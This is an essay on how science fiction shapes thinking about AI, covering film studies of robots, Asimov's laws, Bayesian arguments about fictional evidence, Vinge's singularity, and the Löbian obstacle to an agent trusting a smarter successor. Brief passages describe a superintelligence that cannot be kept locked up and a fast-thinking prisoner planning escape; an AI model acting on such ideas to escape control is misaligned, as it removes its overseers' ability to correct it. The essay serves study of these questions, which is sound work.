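To end a story, the writer has to settle things within the characters' lifetimes. The slow drift into dependence on machines that Butler described has no decisive day. In E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), people already depend on a machine that supplies everything they need, and they worship it. Forster ends the story by making the machine break down. Real technologies rarely come to such a clear end. Cars have transformed daily life and kill more than a million people a year, and no single event has settled whether they were a good idea.

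Films are expensive, which narrows the selection further. The director Lana Wachowski complained, in a remark the Royal Society quotes, that "movies are green-lit based on past movies". Audiences narrow it again because they forget most of what they see. In a 2019 survey by the German Informatics Society, which Hermann cites, the best-known AIs from science fiction were the Terminator, R2-D2, the talking car KITT, Data, Agent Smith from *The Matrix*, and Sonny from *I, Robot*, hardly any of which resemble software that assesses loan applications.

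### Measuring the result

In *Does cinema form the future of robotics?*, engineers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran examined 134 well-known science fiction films and series (Saffari, Hosseini and colleagues, 2021). They found 108 distinct robots, including bodiless AIs such as HAL. Of these, 74 (69 per cent) had a human shape, and 68 of the 74 could deal with people at an almost human level. Film-makers showed less interest in robots of limited intelligence. Saffari and colleagues suggest that this is because the difficulties between people and robots that make an interesting plot only arise when the robots are clever.

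More surprisingly, 49 of the 59 robots that played a servant or assistant stayed loyal to their owners. A plot needs conflict, but evidently the conflict doesn't have to come from a rebellious machine. R2-D2, for example, serves its friends faithfully through a war that other people started. *The Terminator* is a poor guide to how fictional servants usually behave, though it may be the film that people think of first.

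Even researchers who use the count can still think of fictional machines as rebels. In *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims*, Altmeyer, Demetriou and colleagues (2024) cite the study when they warn other researchers against reading human qualities into language models. They say it shows a common plot in which superior machines threaten humanity. Saffari and colleagues do describe such plots, but they don't count them, and the figures on loyalty suggest the opposite.

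The sample has limits. Saffari and colleagues chose films mostly for their current popularity, so about a third dated from the last five years and fewer than 6 per cent from before 1980. Nearly all were in English, and the researchers regretted leaving out Japanese animation. Their list of robots also includes Iron Man, RoboCop, Inspector Gadget and Spider-Man's enemy Dr Otto Octavius, who are all men with machinery attached. Even if all four were counted as humanoid, removing them would lower the humanoid share only from 69 to 67 per cent.

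Calling the picture biased also requires comparing it with real machines, which have changed since 2021. Saffari and colleagues wrote then that the fluent speech of robots in fifty-year-old films was still out of reach. The films came closer to the truth about conversation than about physical form, since language models now converse fluently but most have no body.

For *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction* (2022), Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues worked with critics and writers to classify 115 fictional AI systems. One group consisted of human-like machines with independent roles in society. These usually serve as metaphors for people, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. Others were "buddies" that help with human tasks, and "infrastructure" that manages things like buildings. So fiction does include quieter machines, but Osawa and colleagues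 picked their examples partly for variety, so their sample can't show how rare such machines are.

In *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality* (2019), Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 fictional and non-fictional works and sorted what people want from AI into four hopes, each with a matching fear.

| Hope | Matching fear |
|---|---|
| Immortality: much longer lives | Inhumanity: losing one's identity |
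| Ease: a life free of work | Obsolescence: becoming redundant |
| Gratification: AI fulfils one's desires | Alienation: people become redundant to each other |
| Dominance: power over others | Uprising: the AI turns against its owners |

In their account, control connects each hope with its fear. A general with an obedient robot army can hope for dominance but faces an uprising if the army stops obeying. Another study, presented at one of the Royal Society workshops, used a collection of more than 100,000 film subtitles and also found that control, or its loss, kept recurring in films about AI.

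These pairs suit storytellers, who can start with the hope and get a plot by taking control away. But the survey can't show that plots produced them. Cave and Dihal included non-fiction, and people may hope for long lives and fear losing their jobs without being influenced by fiction. The scheme also doesn't measure how likely any of these outcomes is.

### Asimov's Three Laws

The best-known rules for robots come from a writer who needed them to cause trouble. Isaac Asimov first set out his Three Laws of Robotics in full in the short story "Runaround" (1942). In brief, they are:

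1. A robot must not hurt a person, or let a person come to harm by doing nothing.
2. A robot must obey people, unless this would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless this would break either of the other laws.

In "Runaround", two men on Mercury send a robot called Speedy to fetch selenium, which they need to survive. The selenium pool is dangerous to the robot. The men gave the order casually, and the manufacturer had strengthened Speedy's urge to protect itself because the model was expensive. Speedy approaches until the danger pushes it back as hard as the order pulls it forward, and then it circles the pool. If, to use invented numbers, the order pulled with a constant strength of 2 and the danger pushed back with a strength of 100 divided by the distance in metres, the two would be equal at 50 metres, and Speedy would circle at that distance. According to the robotics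 website Robohub, the men break the deadlock by putting human life at risk in front of Speedy, which triggers the First Law.

Taken literally, the laws would not have produced this story. They put obedience above self-protection, so Speedy should have gone straight to the pool. Asimov created the deadlock by treating the laws as forces of varying strength rather than as a strict ranking.

Asimov found other gaps in his laws of robotics too. In *The Naked Sun* (1957), a detective works out how robots could harm someone without breaking a law. One robot poisons an arrow without knowing that the substance is poison, and another, which doesn't know either, hands the arrow to a boy. The HRI Podcast's *The Laws Of Robotics* (2021) discusses the passage and concludes that nobody can accuse Asimov of ignorance, since he worked out the limits of the laws himself and used them to drive his plots.

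Others took the laws as a starting point for engineering. In 1987 Mitchell Waldrop wrote in AI Magazine that intelligent machines would embody values whether or not their programmers meant them to, and called for "machine ethics", a discipline that would follow only the spirit of Asimov's laws. The encyclopedia article *Machine ethics* credits him with what seems to be the first use of that term. Dihal, in the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, found it "slightly terrifying" that a 100-page US Navy report referred to the laws. She said, "If Asimov's Laws worked perfectly there would be no story!" The report could have referred to the laws without endorsing them, though.

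Asimov bears some of the responsibility. In a 1981 article for the magazine Compute!, he compared his laws of robotics to the principles behind any good tool, which should be safe to use, do its job and last. He also said that the laws were the only way rational people could deal with robots. So he seems to have thought them sensible in principle, even though his stories relied on their failures.

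Asimov's Three Laws leave the hard engineering problems unsolved. Readers already understand "harm", but a programmer would have to define it for the robot, which would then have to predict which of its actions would lead to harm. The ban on harm through inaction is especially demanding, because people hurt themselves all the time. A robot that obeyed it strictly might stop them from climbing mountains or eating too much. Jack Williamson wrote roughly that story in *With Folded Hands*.

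The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson (2005), in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics*, used another of Asimov's stories against the laws. "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) follows Andrew, a robot that learns, makes art and wants to be free. Two young men order Andrew to undress and discuss ordering it to take itself apart. Under the laws, obedience outranks self-protection, so Andrew would have to comply. Anderson argued that if a machine like Andrew has moral standing, it is wrong to make it a slave. Even if it has none, she argued, mistreating it could harden people towards each other, as Immanuel Kant said cruelty to animals does. She concluded that the laws are an unsatisfactory basis for machine ethics either way.

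The part of Anderson's argument that borrows from Kant depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to robots makes people crueller to each other, which "The Bicentennial Man" can't establish. But she can use an invented robot for the rest of her argument. Asimov's laws are supposed to cover every robot, so one possible robot for which they give the wrong answer is enough to show a fault in them, whether or not anyone will ever build it.

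The roboticist Robin Murphy and the systems engineer David Woods proposed replacements for Asimov's laws in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people according to their roles. For example, a hospital robot should take instructions about medicine from a nurse but not from a visitor, whereas Asimov's robots must obey anyone. Their third gives a robot enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it can hand over control to people smoothly and follows the other two laws.

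Murphy and Woods thus moved most of the responsibility from the robot to its makers and operators. Asimov's laws make sense only for a robot that can recognise harm and weigh duties, but a company can be held to a safety standard whatever its robot understands. The same change would ruin "Runaround" as a magazine story, though it would produce a useful accident report. Investigators would ask who had altered Speedy's settings, why nobody had told the men what this would do, and whether anyone had tested the robot near a selenium pool.

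### Fictional evidence

Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who helped found the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that when he brought up advanced AI, people mentioned *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He called it a fallacy to generalise from fictional evidence, meaning invented events that people treat as observations of the real world. In his view, viewers treat a film more like history from another planet, though few think it shows the future. When they hear about a plan to build a very clever machine, they ask whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*.

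Someone once argued to Yudkowsky that connecting brains to computers would not increase intelligence much, and cited Tunç Blumenthal, a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* who comes from a very advanced era but doesn't seem all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Tunç had lost most of his hardware, then realised that he was using details about a fictional character to defend a claim about technology.

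Yudkowsky argued that correcting for known distortions, such as the taste for winnable wars, would not be enough, because a novelist has to choose one outcome while a forecaster can spread belief over many. He illustrated this with a parody in which the hero carries a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability, an iron crowbar with 20 per cent and a black discus with 45 per cent. Even when the hero doesn't know what will happen, the author can't write "I don't know" in place of the next event. The author has to supply details instead, and these make the whole story less probable, by the conjunction rule.

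Yudkowsky also objected to starting a discussion by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix*. He measured the problem in bits, where each bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. Picking out one future from 2¹⁰⁰ equally likely ones takes 100 bits, and the first 98 narrow the candidates to four. So nearly all the evidence is needed to find the few futures worth considering, and someone who starts with *The Matrix* has skipped that step. The figures are only illustrative, since nobody knows how to count possible futures.

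### The selection argument in Bayes's rule

Bayes's rule, the standard rule for changing a belief when new evidence comes in, shows how much a story should count. Let H be the claim that machines will one day revolt against people, and let the evidence be that someone has told a story in which they do. Then:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(story told if H) ÷ P(story told if not H)

The prior and posterior odds describe the belief before and after the evidence. The fraction at the end, the likelihood ratio, compares how probable the story is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false. Writers have good reasons to tell stories about robot revolts whether or not a revolt is coming, so the two probabilities should be nearly the same.

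Suppose that the chance of such a story is 84 per cent if a revolt is coming and 80 per cent if it isn't. The ratio is 84 ÷ 80, or 1.05. Someone who gives the revolt a 10 per cent chance has prior odds of 1 to 9, or about 0.111. Multiplying those odds by 1.05 gives about 0.117, a probability of about 10.4 per cent. Evidence with a ratio of 20 would have raised the same 10 per cent to about 69 per cent.

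A hundred such stories provide little more evidence than the first, because they are not independent. Studios copy successful films and writers read each other, so once one story about a revolt has done well, others will follow regardless of what real machines will do. The ratio for each of these later stories is therefore very close to 1. If the hundred stories were independent and each had a ratio of 1.05, the combined ratio would be 1.05¹⁰⁰, or about 131, which would raise the 10 per cent belief to about 94 per cent.

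The argument also applies to people who dismiss a danger because it sounds like science fiction. If writers would tell stories about a machine revolt whether or not one was likely, those stories aren't evidence against a revolt either. And since almost nobody would film Bostrom's sudden extinction even if it were the most probable disaster, the lack of such films isn't evidence against it.

All this concerns only the fact that somebody told the story. A character may also give a good argument, which readers can assess as they would one in a journal.

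### What a story can still contribute

Bayes's rule only redistributes belief among possibilities that someone has already listed, and a story can add one to the list. *Embodiment in 18th Century Depictions of Human-Machine Co-Creativity* defends 18th-century fiction on these grounds. One of its examples is Dorothy Kilner's tale of an intelligent hackney coach, which sees and hears without sense organs and has a notably English personality. Fiction of this kind can help scientists decide what problem to solve, even though nobody could build a robot from the coach's description, because it takes the machine for granted and explores what living with it would be like. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) likewise credits the genre with giving people scenarios to think about, but admits that apocalyptic ones may undermine confidence in useful applications.

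The history of *WarGames* supports this reply. The film prompted Reagan to ask a question, but the evidence came from General Vessey's inquiry. An engineer who has read "Runaround" could similarly check whether two goals in a real robot might balance each other and leave it stuck. The check can be worth making even if the failure is unlikely, as long as it takes little effort.

Still, the new possibilities were all chosen because they suit a plot. A list collected from films will include several kinds of robot war and probably no sudden extinctions or faulty loan programs. Yudkowsky thought the worst effect of borrowing other people's imaginations was that people stopped using their own. Wider reading helps somewhat. *What can science fiction tell us about the future of artificial intelligence policy?* (Hudson, Finn and Wylie, 2023) looks beyond the killer robot by combining an analysis of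 almost 100 recent works with interviews of technologists, writers and other experts. It would also help to ask which outcomes nobody could sell as a film.

A story by an expert may also serve partly as testimony. Yudkowsky allowed for this when he corrected himself about Vinge's character Tunç. Vinge had thought hard about machine intelligence, so his choice to portray Tunç as crippled deserved some weight, although he might have made it for reasons unrelated to his best forecast.

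A story is probably weak evidence about what machines will do, because the demands of the plot, as well as the author's opinion, shape what the author writes. Suppose that an expert judges correctly 70 per cent of the time whether machines will revolt. If the expert is asked directly and predicts a revolt, the likelihood ratio is 70 to 30, or 2.33, which raises a 10 per cent belief in a revolt to about 21 per cent. Now suppose that the expert writes novels instead. Because revolts sell, the probability that the expert writes about one is 50 per cent after concluding that a revolt is coming and 40 per cent after concluding that it isn't. The chance of the novel is then 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.47 if a revolt is coming, and 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.43 if it isn't. The ratio is only 1.09, which raises the belief to about 10.8 per cent. For the same reason, Vinge's 1993 essay on the technological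 singularity is a better guide to what he expected than his novels are.

Hermann regards fictional AI mainly as a dramatic device and a metaphor for human affairs, and rejects the assumption that stories about AI are forecasts. She takes Data, the android in *Star Trek*, to stand for what it means to be accepted as an equal, and cites a reading of HAL as a picture of organisations that blame "human error" because they cannot admit their own flaws. Elephant in the Lab's *AI science fiction and the need for a human centric approach* reads Skynet and the machine god of *The Matrix* as metaphors for inhumane institutions and ideologies. The hero of Steven Spielberg's *A.I.* is a robot boy who wants his mother's love, but Heffernan (2023), in *Orga is not Mecha*, reads the film as being about a corporation that keeps telling a fairy tale while the seas rise.

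If Hermann is right, her argument further supports Yudkowsky's conclusion. Čapek could have written *R.U.R.* as a play about labour whatever real machines were going to do, so the play has a likelihood ratio of 1 and is no evidence about them. But Hermann blames readers for taking fiction literally, while Yudkowsky blames fiction for influencing how people think.

Hermann disagrees with Cave and Dihal about the remedy. They wrote that stories about intelligent machines should broadly reflect the real state and possibilities of the technology. She accepts this for science communication but not for fiction. One work she criticizes is *The Intelligence Explosion* (2017), a short film that the Guardian promoted as raising important questions about the ethics of AI. A human actor plays its robot, Günther, which becomes superintelligent while a company's staff discuss how to stop it turning evil.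 The film-makers used the conventions of drama to inform the public, and viewers had no way to tell which parts were information.

But people also apply the metaphors to machines, whatever the author intended. Molesworth et al. (2025), in *Metaphors of symbiosis*, argue that films supply templates for thinking about advanced AI to people who have no direct experience of managing it. A manager who has never worked with such a system may think of HAL, even though HAL was really about organisations.

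Hermann also holds that autonomous machines distract from the real risks, which she says are the scoring, nudging and surveillance of people by governments and companies. This claim about technology doesn't follow from her account of metaphor. When she wrote in 2021, she could treat machines that act on their own as a dramatic invention, but companies now sell AI agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. Whether such agents could turn against people depends on how they work and what their makers do, and a play about factory workers isn't evidence either way.

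## Why a mind greater than the author's is hard to write

Early in his career, Vernor Vinge tried to write a story about a human with artificially amplified intelligence. He sent it to John Campbell, who edited the magazine *Analog* and had been Asimov's editor. Campbell rejected it in a letter that opened, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge told the anecdote in his collection *True Names and Other Dangers* (1987), and Arbital's *Vinge's Law* quotes it. Arbital was a website that explained mathematics and AI, and Yudkowsky wrote many of its explanations.

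Campbell's objection applies whatever the plot demands. Even a writer who didn't care about suspense or sales would have only an ordinary brain with which to decide what the amplified man says in everyday conversation. Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or write about them as children or in disguise. He later added an option that Campbell had never mentioned, which is to write about them when they are senile.

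Vinge came to think that the problem affected forecasters as much as novelists. If technology is about to produce minds greater than ours, nobody can work out what happens after that. He called this point a singularity. He first used the word in this sense on a panel at an AI conference in 1982, and set out the idea at length in the 1993 essay *Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by NASA. He thought writers of technically careful science fiction had noticed the problem first, because they increasingly felt "an opaque wall across the future". They could once set galactic empires millions of years away, but now even an empire of a few planets seemed to belong to a time when humans were no longer in charge.

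### Vinge's forecast

Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. AI enthusiasts had been making the same prediction for thirty years, so he gave specific dates, saying he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based this mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He also listed several routes to the same result, including computer networks that "wake up", close links between brains and computers, and biological improvement of the brain.

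Vinge's thirty years ran out in March 2023, but his later limit has not passed. By late 2026 AI systems had solved mathematical problems that specialists had failed to solve for decades. In *Math for AI safety*, the mathematician Lionel Levine (2026) describes AI agents that browse the web, write and run code, and carry out complex projects. So machines have overtaken people at some kinds of intellectual work, and they did so as computer programs, the first of Vinge's routes. But Vinge described minds greater than ours driving progress so fast that people would have to discard their old ways of understanding the world. That has not happened so far. People still decide what the laboratories build and can understand most of what they produce.

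Vinge's dates have therefore held up much better than Good's guess of 1978. Vinge also thought the decisive step might surprise the researchers who took it, and imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters".

Vinge was less consistent about what would follow the singularity. In the interview *Vernor Vinge* (2003), he told Jayme Lynn Blaschke that the world after it is "intrinsically unknowable" to people living before it. Yet in the 1993 essay he wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool, any more than people are the tools of rabbits, and that nobody could keep it locked up for long. He could not have known these things if nothing about greater minds were knowable.

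### Predicting moves and predicting outcomes

Yudkowsky turned Campbell's objection into what he called Vinge's law, the principle that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. The argument is that if an author could work out exactly what a far cleverer character would do in every situation, the author could do the same things and would be just as clever. This contradicts the assumption that the character is cleverer.

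The same reasoning applies to chess. In 1997 the IBM program Deep Blue won a match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. A weak player who could foresee each of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making those moves, so a weak player cannot foresee them. But the same player can be almost certain of losing. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* is named for this state of mind, in which someone is more sure of the outcome than of what the agent will do.

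A player can be surer of a game's result than of the moves that produce it, odd as that may seem. The entry explains this with an imaginary opponent, RandomBlue. Before each move, the weak player writes down how likely Deep Blue is to make each legal move, and RandomBlue picks a move at random according to those odds. The player then has the same expectations about each opponent's next move, but should expect to lose to Deep Blue and may well beat RandomBlue. RandomBlue is weaker because it sometimes picks moves that Deep Blue would reject. If the player always gave a one-in-three chance to the move that Deep Blue would really make, RandomBlue would match Deep Blue through a 40-move game only about once in 12 billion billion games.

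A move that looks bad should worry a player facing Deep Blue, because its search has probably found an advantage the player missed, whereas a move by RandomBlue that looks bad probably is bad.

Predicting that Deep Blue will win requires knowing what it is trying to do. Its programmers knew because they had built it to choose moves that lead towards winning positions. Nobody knows the goal of an unfamiliar superintelligent machine, and Vinge's law doesn't help. At most, one can infer that the machine will probably get what it wants, whether that is to cure malaria or to cover the Earth in solar panels. Arbital's entry suggests that observers could still learn something from what a mind builds. People who found an alien machine full of superconducting cables could guess that the cables carried power efficiently, without knowing what the power was for.

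The limit on predicting moves has exceptions too. A careful child already plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can make moves that the child cannot follow. A reader of Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* objected that a person could work through Deep Blue's calculations on paper and get its exact moves. This is true, but Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second. At one position a second, day and night, a person would need more than six years to reproduce each second of its search.

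The objection does show that Vinge's law is partly about time. Vinge himself used "weak superhumanity" for a mind like ours that runs much faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that differs in quality. A prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have a year to plan during every 32 seconds of theirs, and Vinge expected such a prisoner to escape. To illustrate a difference in quality, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after living a thousand years as a dog. If it wouldn't, extra time might not help a human author understand a strongly superhuman character either.

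### How writers get round the limit

The main advantage authors have when writing a character smarter than themselves is extra time. The science fiction writer Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months. Arthur Conan Doyle could start from the solution and add the clues afterwards, so he did not need to be as quick as Sherlock Holmes.

Yudkowsky listed three tricks of this kind. An author can plant something useful in an early chapter for the character to find later, set only puzzles the character can solve, and decide that a brilliant-sounding plan will work. Readers have most reason to distrust the last trick, because many such plans fail in real life. All three can make a character seem smarter than the author, but they still depend on the author's own intelligence, and none helps much with a character who understands things the author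 never could.

One other solution for such characters is to amplify a mind that starts well below ours. In Vinge's "Bookworm, Run!", which *Analog* published in 1966, a chimpanzee linked to a powerful computer escapes from the research base where scientists gave him the link. His amplified mind is one that a human author can imagine and a human reader can follow. The obvious next step was to amplify a person, and Vinge wrote that this straightforward extrapolation had "precipitated" him over an abyss. He never wrote the "important" story, the sequel about the first amplified human.

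Another solution is to show only what the greater mind chooses to tell people. The Polish writer Stanisław Lem did this in *Golem XIV*, a book of lectures by a supercomputer, with an introduction and an afterword by humans who knew it. The American military built Golem to plan wars, but it loses interest in strategy and prefers to lecture scientists on the human species and on itself. In one lecture it argues that living things exist for the sake of the genetic code they pass on. Because Golem simplifies its ideas for its human audience, the lectures only had to be as good as Lem could make them. Golem eventually stops speaking, and the humans can only guess why.

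Vinge found a third solution for his novel *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), in which the laws of physics keep the greatest minds away from the characters. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* describes the novel's galaxy as four concentric zones. No intelligence is possible in the Unthinking Depths at the core. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where AI stays limited and nothing can travel faster than light. Farther out is the Beyond, where machines can be superhuman and ships can travel faster than light. The outermost zone is the Transcend, where minds become something like gods. Vinge could set the action wherever the characters would be clever enough to be interesting but not too clever to write. He told Blaschke that the zones were "a very tunable restriction on progress". He also mentioned another device, a huge disaster that throws civilisation back to a technology he could describe.

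Nothing known about the real galaxy suggests that it has such zones. Vinge invented them because he believed that an honest space adventure without them would soon run into minds he couldn't write about. That is one reason his novels are a poor guide to what he expected. An author who doubts that there will be a human future may need to invent more to write about one.

### How an agent could trust a cleverer successor

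Some AI researchers have tried to state the problem mathematically. Suppose an AI system can rewrite its own program or build another system to replace it. It should do so only if the new version will pursue the same goals. But if the new version is smarter, the old one cannot predict everything the new one will do.

Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares coined the term "Vingean reflection" for reasoning about a cleverer successor in this situation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) announced their paper in *New report* (2015), which defines the aim as making the first agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even when they are far more intelligent. An "agent" here is any system that chooses actions, and it "trusts" a successor when it concludes that the successor's actions will be acceptable without first working out what they are.

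People often trust a future self to make decisions they have not worked out in advance. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives the example of a driver who plans a route to a new city but leaves the individual steps to a future self. The standard mathematical theory of rational choice handles this kind of trust badly, because it assumes that an agent already knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Such an agent could calculate in advance everything its future self would do, so it would never need to trust that self's judgment.

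Fallenstein and Soares therefore concentrated on agents that use formal proofs. They did not expect real machines to act only on proofs, but they considered formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning. The *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* adds the practical reason that engineers already use formal logic where they need very high reliability, as in autopilot software, and a machine about to replace itself with a smarter one might need at least as much assurance.

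The obvious design is an agent that acts only after proving that the action is safe, and then builds a successor with the same rule. The first agent could try to reason as follows: "My successor will act only if it has proved the action safe. Whatever it proves is true. So whatever it does will be safe." This argument doesn't mention any particular action, which is what the problem requires. The trouble is with the second step, the claim that whatever the successor proves is true.

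### Löb's theorem

The German mathematician Martin Löb published the relevant theorem in 1955. It applies to Peano arithmetic, or PA, the usual set of axioms for the whole numbers, and to any similar system that is at least as strong. Because each proof is a finite string of symbols, a number can stand for it, and PA can then express statements about proofs as statements about numbers. Write □φ for the statement "φ has a proof in PA", and PA ⊢ φ for the fact that such a proof exists. Löb's theorem is then:

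If PA ⊢ (□φ → φ), then PA ⊢ φ.

According to the theorem, PA proves "if φ is provable in PA, then φ" only when it also proves φ itself. This is surprising because the conditional seems only to express confidence in PA, so one might expect PA to prove it for every statement φ.

The proof uses a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let ψ be a sentence equivalent to "if ψ is provable, then φ". A technique of Kurt Gödel's guarantees that PA has such a sentence.
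2. If PA proved ψ, it could also prove that ψ is provable, since checking a proof is mechanical. From these two facts it could prove φ. PA can follow this reasoning too, so PA ⊢ (□ψ → □φ).
3. By assumption, PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). Joining this to step 2 gives PA ⊢ (□ψ → φ).
4. But "if ψ is provable, then φ" is just what ψ amounts to. So PA ⊢ ψ.
5. Since PA proves ψ, it also proves □ψ. With step 3, this gives PA ⊢ φ.

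Now let φ be the false statement 0 = 1. If PA could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it would prove 0 = 1. So unless PA is inconsistent, it cannot prove that it will never prove 0 = 1. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a special case of Löb's.

The first agent's argument needs the same kind of step. "If my successor has proved this action safe, then it is safe" has the form □φ → φ. If the agent could prove this for every possible action, then by Löb's theorem it could also prove that every action is safe, including the unsafe ones. If it proves the step only for actions that it can already prove safe, it still has to examine actions one at a time. The problem doesn't depend on the successor being cleverer, since an agent of this kind cannot approve even an exact copy of itself.

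Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle. It rules out one kind of guarantee but does not stop anyone from building a successor. Companies train new language models without proving anything about them in Peano arithmetic, and people rely on their own future judgment without proving that it will be sound.

### What later work achieved

One way round the obstacle is to give the first agent a stronger system of axioms than its successor. If the first agent has an extra axiom that PA proves only truths, it can trust a successor that uses plain PA. To approve a longer line of successors, it needs a series of such axioms, and each generation has to give one up. This is a strange form of self-improvement, because each new version trusts less mathematics than the one before. An agent that starts with ten of these axioms can approve ten generations, the last of which cannot approve a successor.

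In 2013 Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff named the search for something better "tiling agents". Each agent should be able to approve another of the same pattern, as one tile fits next to an identical tile. Demski and Garrabrant describe two ways to fail. An agent that trusts its successors because it trusts its own proofs runs into Löb's theorem and becomes inconsistent. An agent that trusts them for no reason may put off a task forever. Suppose it has to press a button, but any day will do. Each day it reasons that tomorrow's version will press the button, so it can safely wait, and it never presses it. By 2019 the successful results covered only limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one.

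Another approach replaces proof with degrees of confidence. In logical induction, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, a program gives each mathematical statement a price between 0 and 1, as though it were a share that pays 1 if the statement is true. The program might price "the googolth digit of π is a 7" at 0.1 until someone calculates the digit. The defining condition, as Levine gives it, is that no trader that computes reasonably fast and risks only a limited sum can make unlimited profits from these prices. If the program kept pricing such statements at 0.3 when only a tenth of them were true, a trader could keep making money by selling them, so the program has to improve its prices.

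Garrabrant and colleagues also proved that such a program comes to trust its own later prices. Roughly, if the program learned that it would price a statement at 0.8 next month, it would price the statement at about 0.8 today. This is consistent with Löb's theorem because the program doesn't assume that its later prices are always right. But the result covers only beliefs, and an agent with excellent beliefs can still have the wrong goals. The guarantees also hold only in the long run, and the method is far too slow to use.

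A later theorem about actions, by Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, shows that under certain assumptions an agent that chooses a complete policy in advance never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. One assumption is that the agent knows all logical consequences of its beliefs, so the theorem avoids the difficulty that Vingean reflection is supposed to solve. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to remove that assumption by considering an agent that learns instead. It argues that any apparent advantage of self-modification then shrinks to zero on average over time, though this still requires assumptions about the agent's choices and what it can observe.

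### Checking is easier than finding

All these difficulties come from trying to foresee what a greater mind will do. A critic might reply that people don't need to foresee it if they can check it afterwards, since checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding the factors of 8,051 by trying the prime numbers in order means testing 22 of them before reaching 83, but checking that 83 × 97 is the answer takes one multiplication. A weak mathematician can likewise follow a proof that only a great one could have discovered. So people could perhaps let a cleverer machine find the answers, then check them themselves.

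But the checker needs a criterion, and "Is this new version of the program better?" is too demanding. Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem* that no checker that always reaches a verdict can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. In their example, a program scores 1 if it prints 1 and stops, and 0 otherwise. The current program prints 0. A proposed replacement runs the checker on its own code, then prints 0 if the checker accepts it and 1 if the checker rejects it. Accepting the replacement therefore means approving a program no better than the current one, while rejecting it means turning down a real improvement. The result holds even if the checker can use randomness and be wrong up to a third of the time.

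This leaves room for a cautious checker, which rejects whatever it cannot prove to be good. It will miss some improvements but never approve a bad change. Amin's *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* proposes a similar rule for programs that modify themselves, requiring every change to come with a proof. The machine that suggests a change then has to find the proof, which is hard, while the checker only has to go through its steps. Löb's theorem becomes a problem again if the change replaces the checker and the old checker has to approve everything the new one might accept.

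Moser and colleagues also show that a checker can avoid both mistakes if it evaluates programs with a test of limited length and chooses from a limited list. The guarantee then applies only to the test. They construct a series of updates that each raise the test score and lower the true score.

Checking works best on an exact mathematical statement. Levine notes that AI systems that do mathematics now often produce a formal proof that a computer can check. He also reports an example in which Löb's theorem, which prevents an agent from trusting its copy in general, allows it to cooperate with its copy in a particular game. The game is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both betray. A program called FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates only if it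 can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate when they meet, although each one's choice depends on the other's. Let φ be "both FairBots cooperate". If φ has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, which makes φ true. PA can verify this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□φ → φ). By Löb's theorem, PA ⊢ φ, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues have put this theory into Lean, a program that checks proofs, along with an automated pipeline that writes the cooperation proofs for pairs of programs. Someone who could never have thought of FairBot's argument, and is still baffled after reading it, can rely on the result once Lean has accepted the proof.

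Lean cannot check whether a statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Levine describes a tool that proves inequalities and returns a correct formal proof of something weaker than the mathematician intended. Suppose she wanted to know that x² + 1 is at least 2x for every real number x, and the tool proved it only for whole numbers. Lean will accept the proof, and she will discover the difference only by reading the statement.

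## Why a detailed future seems likelier than it is

Every detail a storyteller adds makes the whole story less probable, but readers often find a more detailed story more believable.

### The conjunction rule

The conjunction rule is the law of probability that two events together are never likelier than either one alone, written P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every case in which both happen is also a case in which A happens, so A must happen at least as often as both do. The rule holds whether or not A and B are related, even if B would cause A.

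Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed how readily people break the rule. They described a woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85 per cent chose the second option, which can't be more probable because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

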